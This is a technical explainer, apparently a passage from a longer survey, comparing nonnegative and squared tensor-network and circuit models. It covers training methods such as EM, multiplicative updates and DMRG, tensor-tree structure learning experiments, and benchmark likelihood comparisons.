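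$$D=\sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\ln V_{ij}-N+(s-N\ln s)-\sum_{i,j}V_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

The bracket is smallest at $s=N$ for any $p$. The last term, $N$ times the NLL of the topic model, is the only other term that depends on the parameters. Normalising the columns of $W$ and the rows of $H$, and collecting the scale factors in $\lambda$, turns one set of parameters into the other.

The algorithms are also nearly the same. EM multiplies the old $a_{ik}$ by a sum of data-to-model ratios, up to normalisation, and Kubjas and colleagues call the two methods essentially equivalent. One difference is that EM updates both tables from the same responsibilities, while Lee and Seung's proof covers updating one matrix with the other held fixed. Hien and Gillis (2020) note in *Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that minimising this divergence is also maximum-likelihood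 estimation when the data are Poisson counts.

Hood and Schein (2026), in *Near-Universal Multiplicative Updates for Nonnegative Einsum Factorization*, extended the rule to any nonnegative tensor network, including chains, and to many other loss functions. The user describes the network in a short string, and the software derives the update. Hood and Schein proved that the updates never increase the loss and that their limit points are stationary. In a case study of Uber pickups in New York, a custom model with 48,580 parameters summarised a table of 725 million entries, and its hidden states corresponded to patterns such as weekday morning commutes and weekend nightlife. But the algorithm computes the model's value for every entry of the table, so it cannot fit a model of 784-pixel black-and-white images, which would need a table of $2^{784}$ entries.

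### Projected gradients and reparameterisation

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest allowed point. If the only constraint is nonnegativity, it replaces negative entries with zero. If the entries must also sum to 1, it first subtracts from every entry the amount that makes the remaining positive entries sum to 1, then replaces negative entries with zero. For example, (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0).

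In the matrix example, the gradient at $h=(1,1)$ is (−1, 1). A step size of 0.25 gives (1.25, 0.75), the same result as the multiplicative update. Lee and Seung show that the multiplicative update is always a gradient step in which each entry's step size is its current value divided by the sum of the corresponding column of $W$. A step size of 1 happens to land on the solution, (2, 0). A step size of 4 gives (5, −3), which projection changes to (5, 0), and the divergence rises from 1.05 to 4.67.

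Choosing the step size is difficult because the derivative of $-\ln p$ is $-1/p$, which is unbounded as $p$ approaches zero. Lesens, Cohen and Uçar (2026), in *An Efficient Newton Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, point out that the usual guarantee of a safe step size for gradient descent therefore fails. Projection can also make a record's NLL infinite by setting to zero every entry that contributes to that record's probability.

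Reparameterisation avoids the constraint altogether. One writes a nonnegative entry as $e^{\phi}$, or a set of probabilities as a softmax,

$$\theta_k=\frac{e^{\phi_k}}{\sum_l e^{\phi_l}}$$

and trains the unconstrained $\phi$'s with any gradient method. For a mixture, the derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to $\phi_k$ is the average responsibility minus the current weight. In the coin example this is 0.462 − 0.5 = −0.038 for the first coin. EM moves the weight straight to 0.462, whereas a gradient step of size 1 moves it to 0.481. A softmax weight can approach zero but never reach it, and its gradient shrinks along with it.

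In long chains, the more immediate problem is overflow. Hameed and Rabusseau (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Tensor Networks*, prove that with standard random starting values, the expected output of a nonnegative chain grows exponentially with its length. If the entries are around 1 and the bond dimension is 32, multiplying 784 tables gives about $10^{1180}$, which is far too large for standard floating-point arithmetic. The problem is milder in a squared chain because positive and negative terms partly cancel, but the variance of its amplitudes also grows exponentially.

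Their remedy is to rescale the running vector after each multiplication and add up the logarithms of the scale factors separately. Programs for hidden Markov models have long used a similar trick. On 20 standard data sets, plain gradient training failed on every one with 100 or more variables, while the rescaled version finished on all of them, including one with 1,556 variables.

Gradient training with exponentials can still be slow. Hood and Schein compared their multiplicative updates with Adam, a gradient optimiser, which they ran on log-transformed parameters at six learning rates. The multiplicative updates reached less than half of Adam's test loss and converged up to 90 times faster. The data were large tables of event counts and trade values, so the result may not extend to long chains fitted to individual records.

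### Local optima, zeros and slow convergence

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best model, because the NLL is not convex in all the parameters together. In the coin example, head probabilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit equally well, since only the names of the coins differ, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an NLL of 2.079, three times the minimum. EM stays at this point if it starts there, because two identical coins always receive equal responsibilities.

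Kubjas and colleagues ran EM from random starting points on the four-by-four ring table, with three hidden states. More than 98% of the runs reached one of the eight best models, with an NLL of 2.210. The rest stopped at worse solutions, with NLLs of 2.253 and 2.384. This table is very small, and larger models can have far more stationary points. Hood and Schein report that one of their models sometimes converged quickly to a poor solution, and recommend several random starts.

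Parameters can also get stuck at zero. EM and multiplicative updates multiply each parameter by a factor, so a parameter stops changing when that factor is 1 or when the parameter itself is zero. A parameter at zero stays there even if raising it would improve the likelihood. Hood and Schein prevent this by keeping every entry above a tiny positive floor.

Often, however, the best fit does have some parameters at zero. This is true of any best fit on the boundary of the set of possible models, and such fits were common among the large random tables in the previous section. In a second simulation, Kubjas and colleagues drew the data from a model with the right number of hidden states. With at least 20 samples per table entry, almost none of the best fits were on the boundary. With 10 samples per entry, 13% were on it for four-by-four tables with three states, and 23% for five-by-five tables.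 A boundary solution can therefore be a sign of too little data, as well as of a model with too few states.

Multiplicative updates approach such zeros slowly. In the matrix example, the second entry of $h$ should be zero. It falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.57 and 0.45 in the first three steps, but is still about 0.015 after 100 steps and 0.0015 after 1,000. The factor approaches 1 as the entry shrinks, so each step removes a smaller fraction. The divergence is only 0.0003 after 100 steps, so the likelihood is almost perfect long before the parameters are. This matters if someone intends to read the parameters, because a hidden state that should not occur can keep a small weight.

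Lesens and colleagues explain why this method is hard to speed up. Each multiplicative update minimises an upper bound on the loss that treats every entry separately, and they prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds everywhere. They instead propose a Newton method, which uses second derivatives to account for how the entries interact. With $R$ hidden states, the computation per iteration grows with $R^2$ instead of $R$, but the method makes enough progress per iteration to compete with the fastest existing algorithms. Multiplicative updates remain among the best on many data sets.

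### Curvature in circuits

Second derivatives are unusually easy to compute in a nonnegative circuit. If all weights except $\theta$ are fixed, the output usually has the form $p=a\theta+b$, so the second derivative of $-\ln p$ is $(a/p)^2$, the square of the first derivative. The two passes that EM already makes therefore give the total curvature, which is the sum of these squares over all the weights. Small weights can make this curvature very large. If only one branch gives a record nonzero probability, and its weight is 0.01, then $a/p$ is 100 and the curvature for that weight is 10,000.

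Sharp curvature often accompanies overfitting, so researchers have tried adding a penalty for it. Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits*, tested this on 20 binary data sets. With 1% of the training data, the penalty improved the test NLL by 7.1% on average. With all the data, it made the test NLL worse on 18 of the 20. (Another table in the paper puts the average loss with all the data at only 0.3%, so the size of the harm is uncertain.)

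They trace the problem to the way a sum node's curvature splits into two factors. One is the square of how much the data use the node, and the other is the sharpness of the node's own mixture. Their revised penalty acts mainly on nodes that are sharp in themselves, and the M-step still has a closed formula:

$$\theta_c=\frac{N_c+\sqrt{N_c^2+4\lambda\mu\omega N_c}}{2\lambda}$$

Here $N_c$ is the expected count for branch $c$, $\mu$ is the penalty strength, $\omega$ is larger for sharper nodes, and $\lambda$ makes the weights sum to 1. The weights are never negative, and rare branches get more than their proportional share. This version matched or beat unpenalised training on 17 of the 20 data sets, mostly by small margins.

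### What squared chains can use instead

Squared chains can be trained with the density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), a method from quantum physics that is not available for nonnegative chains. DMRG inserts invertible matrices and their inverses at the shared indices to put the chain in canonical form, where every table is orthogonal except one table or two adjacent ones. The orthogonal tables drop out of the normaliser $Z$, which is the sum of the squared entries of what remains.

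Each step merges two neighbouring tables, improves the merged table by gradient descent, and splits it again with a singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple products, ordered by size. Keeping only the largest products gives the best approximation in squared error, and the squares of the discarded singular values add up to exactly the amount of $Z$ that is lost. The method can therefore choose the bond dimension as it trains. The problem is still not convex, so a squared chain can also get stuck.

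An SVD cannot do the same for a nonnegative chain. If all entries of a matrix are positive, its leading singular vectors can be chosen positive, and all the others are orthogonal to them, so they must contain both signs. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\frac32\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Taking absolute values in the factors would make every entry of the product 2 and erase the dependence between the variables. Hameed and Rabusseau note that a nonnegative chain would need a different decomposition at each step, one that finds the best nonnegative factors. Finding these factors is itself a nonnegative factorisation problem, with the difficulties described above.

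DMRG is slower than gradient training and harder to run in parallel. On images of handwritten digits, Hameed and Rabusseau measured 1.20 seconds per update for DMRG and 0.12 for their rescaled gradient method on the same type of squared chain. However, DMRG reached a lower test NLL, 0.129 nats per pixel compared with 0.168 for the gradient method. A nonnegative chain with exponentials, trained by the gradient method, scored 0.136, so the squared chain did better than the nonnegative one only when trained with DMRG. Part of DMRG's advantage over gradient training may come from model size, since DMRG can adjust its bond dimensions and the gradient runs fixed them at 32.

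## What happened when the two kinds of tensor tree were trained on the same data?

In the most direct comparison, Akamatsu and colleagues trained a nonnegative tree, a Born-machine tree and a hybrid on five kinds of data. The hybrid is a nonnegative tree that takes its starting shape from the Born machine. The Born machine reached the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL), and the nonnegative trees usually came close. All three methods can change the tree's shape during training, so each produces both a distribution and a diagram of which variables belong together.

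### A Born machine that rearranges its branches

A chain or a balanced tree fixes in advance which variables are near each other. Harada, Okubo and Kawashima (2025), in *Tensor tree learns hidden relational structures in data to construct generative models*, removed this restriction for Born machines. Sixteen variables can form about $2\times10^{14}$ different binary trees, far too many to try, so their method changes the tree one bond at a time. (A bond is the link between two tables that share an index.)

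Multiplying two neighbouring tables and summing over their shared index gives a fused table with four indices:

$$T_{ijkl}=\sum_m A_{ijm}\,B_{mkl}$$

Each of these four indices leads to a different branch of the tree. The fused table can split back into two tables in three ways, because $i$ can be paired with $j$, $k$ or $l$. Harada and colleagues improve the fused table by gradient descent, try all three splits, and keep the one with the least mutual information across the new bond. They then move to a neighbouring bond.

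Mutual information measures how much the variables on one side of a bond reveal about those on the other. If $a$ and $b$ are the two parts of a record, the method estimates it from the model's probabilities for $M$ training records as

$$I(A,B)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{p(a^{(m)},b^{(m)})}{p(a^{(m)})\,p(b^{(m)})}$$

Suppose four fair bits satisfy $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_4 = x_3$. If the split pairs $x_1$ with $x_2$, the mutual information across the bond is zero. If it pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$, each side determines the other completely, and the mutual information is 2 ln 2, or 1.386 nats. A bond of dimension 2 can carry at most ln 2, so a tree with that split could not represent the data. Choosing the split with the lowest mutual information puts strongly dependent variables next to each other.

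The search compares only three local options at a time, so it may miss a better tree that requires several changes at once. *Tree tensor networks for many-body localization in two dimensions* (2025) uses a similar search in quantum physics and warns that it is likely to get stuck in a local minimum. *Hierarchical Search of Tree Tensor Networks for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) describes a search over larger parts of the tree, but uses it to compress data rather than model probabilities.

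Even so, the local search worked well for Harada and colleagues. On handwritten digits with 1,024 pixels, they started from a random tree, and at bond dimensions around 10 the final NLL was comparable to that of a balanced tree built from the pixel positions. They also trained a tree on 436 stocks. The data recorded only whether each stock had done better or worse than average, but companies in the same industry mostly ended up in the same branches.

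Kawashima explains in a newsletter article, *テンソルツリーによる生成モデル構築のスキーム*, that nobody could read the parts of a squared tree as probabilities, so the group developed a version with nonnegative tables.

### The nonnegative version and the hybrid

The nonnegative version follows the same steps, with changes to keep every entry at zero or above:

1. Multiply two neighbouring tables into a fused table.
2. Update the fused table by projected gradient descent.
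3. For each of the three splits, find two nonnegative tables whose product approximates the fused table, then improve each of them with ten more projected gradient updates.
4. Keep the split with the least mutual information across the new bond, and move on.

Step 3 is where the two methods differ most. The Born machine splits the fused table with a singular value decomposition, while the nonnegative version has to repeat multiplicative updates until they converge. Akamatsu and colleagues report how much longer the nonnegative tree took to train:

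| Data | Bond dimension | Training time relative to the Born machine |
|---|---|---|
| Structured synthetic data | 2 | usually about 1, at most 1.7 |
| Random data | 2 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| DNA | 4 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Random data | 4 | 2.4 to 6 |
| Random data | 10 | up to about 127 |

The factorisation involves a 4 × 4 matrix at bond dimension 2 and a 100 × 100 matrix at bond dimension 10. The updates also need many more iterations at bond dimension 10, especially if the data have no structure. The method is therefore practical for small bond dimensions but could be very slow for large ones.

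The hybrid method first trains a Born machine and keeps only the shape of its tree. It then fills the tables with new nonnegative starting values and trains them with the nonnegative method, which can still change the shape. The finished model is as readable as any other nonnegative tree.

### Memorising random strings

The simplest experiment used ten random strings of 64 bits and bond dimensions of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Akamatsu and colleagues repeated it with ten different sets of strings. The lowest possible NLL is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, while a model that treats every bit as a fair coin flip has an NLL of 44.4 nats.

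At bond dimension 10, a nonnegative tree of any shape can reach the minimum, because each shared index can record which of the ten strings the model is producing. In training, the Born machine came close to the minimum. The nonnegative tree with a fixed shape did not do so consistently, but the hybrid and the nonnegative tree that could rearrange its branches did. The fixed tree's failures therefore came from training, not from a lack of expressive power.

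This is a test of memorisation, because the best model gives zero probability to every string outside the training set. It shows that the training works, but is little evidence of whether the models can learn a pattern that extends to new data.

A second experiment tested whether the trees could connect distant variables. The strings again had 64 bits, but the middle 32 were either all 0 or all 1, and only the 16 bits at each end were random. With just ten strings, the bits at one end almost certainly identify the string and so determine the bits at the other end. A chain would have to pass this information through all the tables in the middle. Starting from random trees, all three methods moved the two ends together into one strongly connected region.

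Harada and colleagues had already shown on a longer, 128-bit version that this rearrangement can lower the NLL. A Born machine with a fixed chain got stuck above ln 10, while one that could rearrange its structure reached ln 10.

### AND and XOR

The next experiment tested whether the methods could discover a simple rule. Each 48-bit record contained two random 16-bit numbers and a 16-bit result. In one dataset, each result bit $C$ was the AND of the corresponding input bits, $A$ and $B$, so it was 1 only if both were 1. In the other, it was their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The correct tree has 16 separate groups of three bits. Akamatsu and colleagues used 1,000 training records and a bond dimension of 2, and ran each method ten times, starting each run from a random tree.

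All three methods found the 16 groups in the AND data. On the XOR data, the Born machine and the hybrid found them, but the nonnegative tree on its own had difficulty reaching the correct structure.

A nonnegative tree can represent XOR, so an inability to represent it does not explain this result. A table containing only zeros and ones can set its shared index to the XOR of $A$ and $B$, and the next table can match that index to $C$. If the tree has learned every group, its expected NLL is 32 ln 2, or 22.2 nats, because only the 32 input bits are random. Each group it misses adds 0.693 nats.

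XOR data are difficult because they contain no pairwise correlations. If $A$ is known and $B$ is not, $C$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of every other pair in the group, so the rule appears only when all three bits are considered together. In the AND data, $A$ and $C$ share 0.216 nats of mutual information, so a tree can improve by bringing two of the bits together before the third joins them.

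The training steps suggest why this matters. Suppose a fused table is next to $A$ and $B$, but $C$ is far away. $A$ and $B$ alone look like two independent coin flips, which the model may already fit perfectly. If it does, the gradient won't change the fused table unless the index leading towards $C$ already carries the value of $C$. But passing that value along the path doesn't improve the fit until the tables near $A$ and $B$ use it.

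The hybrid avoids this problem by starting with the three bits in the same small branch. A single fused table can have $A$, $B$ and $C$ on three of its indices, so the model can learn the rule in one update. Once the model has learned the group, the mutual information criterion helps keep it together. The bond between a complete group and the rest of the tree carries no information, while separating $C$ from $A$ and $B$ would require a bond carrying at least 0.693 nats.

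This account does not explain why the Born machine succeeded when it started from a random tree, since it faced the same lack of pairwise correlations. Akamatsu and colleagues think that training is generally easier without a nonnegativity constraint. Harada and colleagues suggest that the singular value decomposition is more stable than nonnegative factorisation. The experiment changes both the constraint and the factorisation method, so we cannot tell from it which of them matters.

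For comparison, Akamatsu and colleagues used Ward clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. They measured distance by how often two bits differ. In the AND data, $A$ and $C$ differ in about a quarter of the records and unrelated input bits differ in half, so Ward clustering found all 16 groups. In the XOR data, every pair differs in about half the records, so Ward clustering failed.

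The trees also give more information than the clusters. Once a tree of either kind has found a group, one can read the rule from its marginals, which give the probabilities of all eight combinations of the three bits.

### Recovering a network with hidden variables

The first three experiments had no hidden variables to recover. For the fourth, Akamatsu and colleagues generated data from a random tree with 15 hidden bits and 16 visible bits at its leaves. The bit at the top was random. Each bit below it copied the bit above with probability 0.8 and took the opposite value with probability 0.2. The methods saw only the 16 visible bits and used a bond dimension of 2, the same as in the true network. (The paper's text gives the number of samples as 100,000, but its table of settings gives a million.)

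Leaves that are farther apart are more weakly correlated. Two bits with the same parent have a correlation of 0.36, and each extra step between them multiplies it by 0.6. At eight steps the correlation is about 0.017, which is still detectable with 100,000 samples.

All three methods recovered the tree and had similar NLLs. For each method, all ten runs ended with the same tree, as measured by the cluster information distance, which compares how two trees divide their leaves and is zero when they agree completely.

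Akamatsu and colleagues then used an approximate nonnegative CP decomposition to turn the nonnegative tree's tables into transition matrices. The probabilities in these matrices clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, as they should. This is the clearest demonstration of what readability can offer, because the trained model's parameters matched the process that produced the data, including variables absent from the training data.

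However, the test was well suited to the nonnegative tree. The data came from a hidden Markov model on a tree, which is the kind of model a nonnegative tree can represent, and the researchers gave it the correct number of hidden states. They also measured consistency on only one random network. The result does not show what the hidden states would mean if the real process had loops or more states than the model.

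It also does not show that the method can find causes, although the University of Tokyo's press release, *Scheme for building generative models with tensor trees* (2026), describes the method as a way to estimate causal relationships. Mutual information is symmetric. If a fair bit $A$ determines $B$ with probability 0.8, the resulting distribution is the same as if $B$ had determined $A$. Harada and colleagues recovered the connections in three Bayesian networks, one of which included an XOR, but acknowledged that their results did not explicitly detect the direction of dependence.

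### DNA from 16 carnivores

The only experiment with real data used the mitochondrial gene cytochrome b from 16 species, including cats, bears, seals and a dog. Each of the gene's 1,140 positions was one record, made up of one letter (A, C, G or T) from each species.

Here the hidden variables can naturally be interpreted as the letters in extinct ancestors. With a bond dimension of 4, each hidden variable has one state for each letter, and the transition matrices describe mutation. Akamatsu and colleagues did not specify a standard model of evolution, so the method had to learn these matrices along with the tree.

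They ran each method ten times and examined the hybrid tree with the best NLL. It largely agreed with the accepted classification. The cat-like animals were in the right groups down to the level of genus, and the snow leopard was correctly placed with the other members of *Panthera*, although the dataset used an older name that puts it in a separate genus. There were two main errors:

- The red panda was next to the bears, when it should have been closer to the weasels and raccoons.
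- The dog family branched off in the wrong place. Biologists think dogs separated first and bears next, which would put weasels and raccoons closer to seals.

Ward clustering was about as accurate. It placed the red panda correctly but separated the small cats from the big cats. The DNA experiment therefore does not show that a tensor tree classifies better than this much simpler method. The tensor tree's advantage is that it also estimates mutation probabilities.

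Those estimates were plausible. The names of the hidden states are arbitrary, so the matrix for a branch with no mutations may swap the letters, but each row and column should still have one entry near 1. Nearly all the matrices had this form, which means mutations were rare. But this is a fairly weak check, because most positions in the gene vary little between the species.

Across runs, the nonnegative methods produced similar trees but more varied NLLs. Akamatsu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods prioritise finding a good structure. The result also means that two runs can find the same relationships among species but assign different probabilities, so the tree is more reliable here than the numbers in its tables.

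The model has about 900 table entries, and the researchers trained it on all 1,140 positions. Without held-out data, it is hard to know how well the mutation probabilities generalise. A more informative test would compare the tree with established phylogenetics software, which fits the same general kind of model with stronger assumptions about mutation.

### How the likelihoods compared

Akamatsu and colleagues conclude that the Born machine had the best NLL on the random strings, the bitwise operations, the Bayesian network and the DNA, and describe the nonnegative tree's performance as comparable but not better. The differences were small on the Bayesian network. The starting shape strongly affected the nonnegative tree's performance on XOR.

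They attribute the Born machine's lead to its unconstrained training and its greater expressive power. The experiments mostly support the first explanation. A nonnegative tree of the same size can represent the target exactly for ten strings at bond dimension 10, for AND and XOR, and for the Bayesian network, so any shortfall there must come from training. Expressive power could matter for the random strings at smaller bond dimensions and for the DNA, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

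The comparison is also small, with at most 64 variables per dataset and either ten runs per method or ten random datasets per experiment. It did not include neural networks or the larger image and stock datasets that Harada and colleagues used for their Born machine. An earlier paper, *Tree Tensor Networks for Generative Modeling* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), found that a Born machine with a fixed tree beat a classic tree-shaped graphical model but was well behind the best generative models of the time.

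The journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology* published the comparison in January 2026. The group's other recent work has focused on the Born machine. In an August 2025 talk, Harada, Kawashima and Okubo presented a way to improve its training by gradually changing the batches of data. Kawashima writes that the group is still looking for important applications that use the trees' strengths.

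### Can a Born machine be converted into a nonnegative tree?

The hybrid keeps the Born machine's tree structure but not its parameter values. Converting the trained Born machine directly would be more convenient, because it would combine its easier training with readable parameters. Rotating a shared index leaves the model's output unchanged, so the right rotations might remove the negative entries.

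Akamatsu and colleagues conjecture that such rotations exist under a condition on the Born machine's entanglement entropy. This quantity comes from the singular values $a_i$ at a bond:

$$S=-\sum_i a_i^2\ln a_i^2$$

It is always at least as large as the mutual information across the bond. The conjecture is that if the two quantities have the same total over all bonds, a sequence of rotations can turn the Born machine into a nonnegative tree. The researchers have neither a proof nor a method for finding the rotations.

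The AND rule shows how a conversion could work. Suppose a tree groups $A$ with $C$ and leaves $B$ on the other side of a bond. The four valid records are equally likely, so each has an amplitude of 1/2. With rows for $(A,C)$ = (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and columns for $B$ = 0 and 1, the amplitudes are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

A singular value decomposition gives the shared index one state based on the sum of the two columns and another, with negative entries, based on their difference. Rotating the index by 45 degrees makes the index a copy of $B$ and all the entries nonnegative. Each record then uses only one state of the index, so there are no cross terms, and squaring every entry gives a valid nonnegative model of the same distribution.

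In this example the entanglement entropy is 0.562 nats and the mutual information is 0.347, so the conjecture's condition fails. The conversion still works, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. Akamatsu and colleagues found that in their trained Born machines the two totals were close for XOR but differed for AND by an amount that grew with the number of bits.

Some condition is necessary because rotations do not change the bond dimension, and some distributions need a much larger bond dimension in a nonnegative model than in a Born machine. The earlier distribution proportional to $(i-j)^2$ is one example.

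An approximate conversion may be more practical. Tang, Chen and Ying (2026), in *Variational inference and density estimation with non-negative tensor of hierarchical Tucker format*, start with a signed tree that approximates the probabilities directly, without squaring. They look for a rotation at each bond that makes the signed tables close to nonnegative, then use the result to initialize the fitting of a nonnegative tree. In one test with 32 variables, this initialization led to a relative error of 9.5%, compared with 15% for one based on multiplicative updates.

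They also tested the method on samples from two physical models, using a bond dimension of 16. For a simple magnet with 32 binary variables, the nonnegative tree had an NLL of 21.89 nats, compared with 21.85 for the true distribution and 22.18 for independent fair coins. For a quantum magnet with 64 variables, whose probabilities are squared amplitudes, the tree had an NLL of 43.52 nats, compared with 43.02 for the true distribution and 44.36 for fair coins. The tree captured most of the structure in both cases, but less of it in the quantum one. Neither test began with a trained Born machine, so the exact conversion that Akamatsu and colleagues propose remains an open problem.

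## How much likelihood does nonnegativity cost on benchmark data?

On most benchmarks, the best squared models reach a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than nonnegative models with the same number of parameters. The gap is often modest, and much of it can come from squaring alone, without negative parameters. Among the small tensor trees in the previous section, the Born machine also outperformed the nonnegative tree, but usually not by much.

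### Three causes of a gap

A model can score worse than another on test data for three reasons:

- Representation: no setting of its parameters comes close to the true distribution. The theorems on expressive efficiency concern only this cause.
- Optimisation: a good setting exists, but training doesn't find it.
- Generalisation: training finds a setting that fits the training records but not new ones.

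Training scores help to distinguish poor generalisation from failed optimisation. If a model fits the training data better than another model but the test data worse, the problem is generalisation. Optimisation failures are easiest to prove when one class of models contains another. For example, every squared circuit with nonnegative weights is also a squared circuit with real weights, so the best real-weight circuit must fit the training data at least as well as the best nonnegative one of the same shape. If the trained real-weight circuit has a higher training NLL than the trained nonnegative one, its optimisation has failed.

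### Early fits to small data sets

Glasser and colleagues fitted chains to six small data sets, including congressional votes, tumour records and a Swiss survey of family life. They trained on each complete data set without regularisation, so the results measure the models' capacity, not how well they predict new records. At equal bond dimension, Born machines and locally purified states reached clearly lower negative log-likelihoods than nonnegative chains on all six data sets.

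Models with the same bond dimension can differ in size. The complex locally purified states had four times as many real parameters as a nonnegative chain, because each complex entry takes two real numbers and these states had an extra index with two values. Real Born machines had the same number of parameters as nonnegative chains and still did better.

They also tested generalisation on the Swiss data, which record a person's family situation at each age from 15 to 30 as one of eight states. They used 1,000 people for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and repeated the training from 20 random starting points. Born machines and locally purified states again did better than the two nonnegative models, hidden Markov models and nonnegative chains, even at small bond dimensions, and their scores varied less between starting points. The two nonnegative models had similar training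 scores, but at larger sizes only the nonnegative chains kept improving on the test data.

### Continuous tabular data

In their work on subtractive mixtures, Loconte and colleagues compared circuits on five standard continuous data sets. Unlike Glasser and colleagues, they included a squared circuit with only nonnegative parameters as a control. The table shows the best test NLL for circuits built on balanced binary trees. The NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. The last column gives results for a neural spline flow, a neural network that transforms simple noise into data through invertible steps.

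| Data set (variables) | Nonnegative | Squared, nonnegative parameters | Squared, real parameters | Neural spline flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (6) | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| Gas (8) | −5.56 | −8.24 | −10.98 | −13.09 |
| Hepmass (21) | 22.45 | 21.47 | 20.41 | 14.01 |
| MiniBooNE (43) | 32.11 | 29.46 | 26.92 | 9.22 |
| BSDS300 (63) | −123.30 | −126.85 | −128.38 | −157.31 |

The real squared circuit beat the nonnegative one on every data set, by 0.06 to 5.42 nats per record. On Gas, Hepmass and MiniBooNE, about half of the gain came from squaring and half from allowing negative parameters. On BSDS300, which consists of small patches of photographs, squaring alone accounted for 70% of the gain.

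These are the best results from a search over settings, but the gaps remained when Loconte and colleagues trained the chosen models five more times. The results were less consistent for chain-like circuits, which split off one variable at a time, and on Power the nonnegative circuit had the better average over five runs.

Training was also less reliable with negative parameters. The squared circuits were more sensitive to their starting values than the nonnegative circuits, and they did better when all their parameters started nonnegative, although many became negative during training. On BSDS300 with Gaussian inputs, allowing negative parameters raised the squared circuit's test NLL by 11 nats.

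The benefit of subtraction also depends on the input distributions. Loconte and colleagues divided two-dimensional shapes, such as rings, into a 32 × 32 grid and fitted models to them using two kinds of input. With categorical inputs, which have a separate probability for each of the 32 values, subtraction gave no clear advantage. These inputs can already put a gap anywhere. With binomial inputs, which have a single peak and far fewer parameters, subtraction helped considerably. Loconte and colleagues think this dependence on the inputs explains why they saw no improvement from subtraction in preliminary tests on images.

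### Sentences from a language model

Loconte and colleagues also trained circuits to imitate GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on eight million sentences it had generated, each up to 32 tokens long. The nonnegative circuit was a hidden Markov model with separate tables at each position, and the squared circuit was close to a Born machine.

With 128 or more hidden states, the squared circuits had significantly better test scores than the nonnegative ones. With 64 states the difference was not significant, and with 32 the nonnegative circuits did better (the one-sided test gave a p-value of 1.0). These tests pooled runs with different learning rates and starting values, so they compare typical runs rather than the best ones. The squared circuits also fitted the training sentences much better than the test sentences, a sign of overfitting.

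Both kinds of circuit had a much higher NLL than GPT-2, the model they were imitating. GPT-2's NLL on the training sentences was about 52 nats, while the circuits' NLLs were roughly 70 nats or more.

### Twenty binary data sets

The clearest evidence about the three causes comes from Wang and Van den Broeck, who trained seven kinds of circuit on 20 binary data sets, including film ratings, web page visits and the words in news articles. The plain nonnegative circuit and the three squared circuits all had eight states per hidden variable and the same number of weights. The squared circuits differed only in whether their weights were nonnegative, real or complex. Each score is an average of five runs.

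On the test data, the squared circuit with real weights did worse than the plain nonnegative circuit on 15 of the 20 data sets. On EachMovie, a set of film ratings, its NLL was 62.03 nats, compared with 52.83 for the plain circuit. But the squared circuit with nonnegative weights beat the plain one on all 20, by an average of 1.07 nats and a median of 0.35.

This gain cannot come from subtraction, because the square of a nonnegative circuit is also a nonnegative circuit. Squaring produces a larger mixture whose components share parameters. Suppose a mixture over two binary variables has two equally likely components, and each variable is 1 with probability 0.9 in one component and 0.1 in the other. Squaring gives a mixture of three components, where this probability is 0.988, 0.012 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.477, 0.477 and 0.046. All three weights are positive, so each component is still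 a readable hidden state. But the original two components determine the third, so it cannot be adjusted separately.

In the same way, eight states per hidden variable become 36 distinct pairs of states. The squared circuit is therefore a nonnegative model with more hidden states than the plain circuit but no more parameters. Comparing the squared circuits with each other measures the effect of subtraction. The table gives the number of data sets, out of 20, on which each squared circuit had the lower NLL.

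| Weights of the squared circuit | Beats plain nonnegative circuit (training) | Beats plain nonnegative circuit (test) | Beats squared circuit with nonnegative weights (training) | Beats squared circuit with nonnegative weights (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| Real | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex | 20 | 17 | 14 | 7 |

Wang and Van den Broeck attribute the weak results of real and complex weights at least partly to overfitting. This explanation fits the complex weights well. On seven data sets, the complex squared circuit had a better training score than the nonnegative one but a worse test score. On a set of BBC news articles, its training score was 5.3 nats better and its test score was 4.3 nats worse.

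The squared circuit with real weights had a worse training score than the nonnegative squared circuit on 17 of the 20 data sets. On EachMovie, its training NLL was 63.26 nats, against 52.19 for the nonnegative circuit. Optimisation must have failed on these 17 data sets, because overfitting does not worsen training scores and the real circuit can represent every distribution the nonnegative one can.

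One possible reason is that a squared model's NLL becomes infinite when a record's amplitude is zero. If a record has a positive amplitude and a better solution requires a negative one, the amplitude would have to pass through zero when training takes small steps. Complex amplitudes avoid this problem because they can go around zero, as do nonnegative circuits because their amplitudes never change sign. This would also explain why Loconte and colleagues got better results from nonnegative starting values, but neither group tested it.

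The other three circuits were Inception circuits, which have some hidden variables inside the square and some outside it. One of them had the best test score of the seven circuits on 13 data sets (14 according to the paper's text). The Inception circuits had 4,096 weights in each sum layer, compared with 64 in the other circuits, so their advantage may come from size. The complex version had the best training score on 17 data sets but the best test score on only six. Overall, a circuit with only nonnegative weights, either squared or Inception, had the best test score on 13 of the 20 data sets.

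### ImageNet

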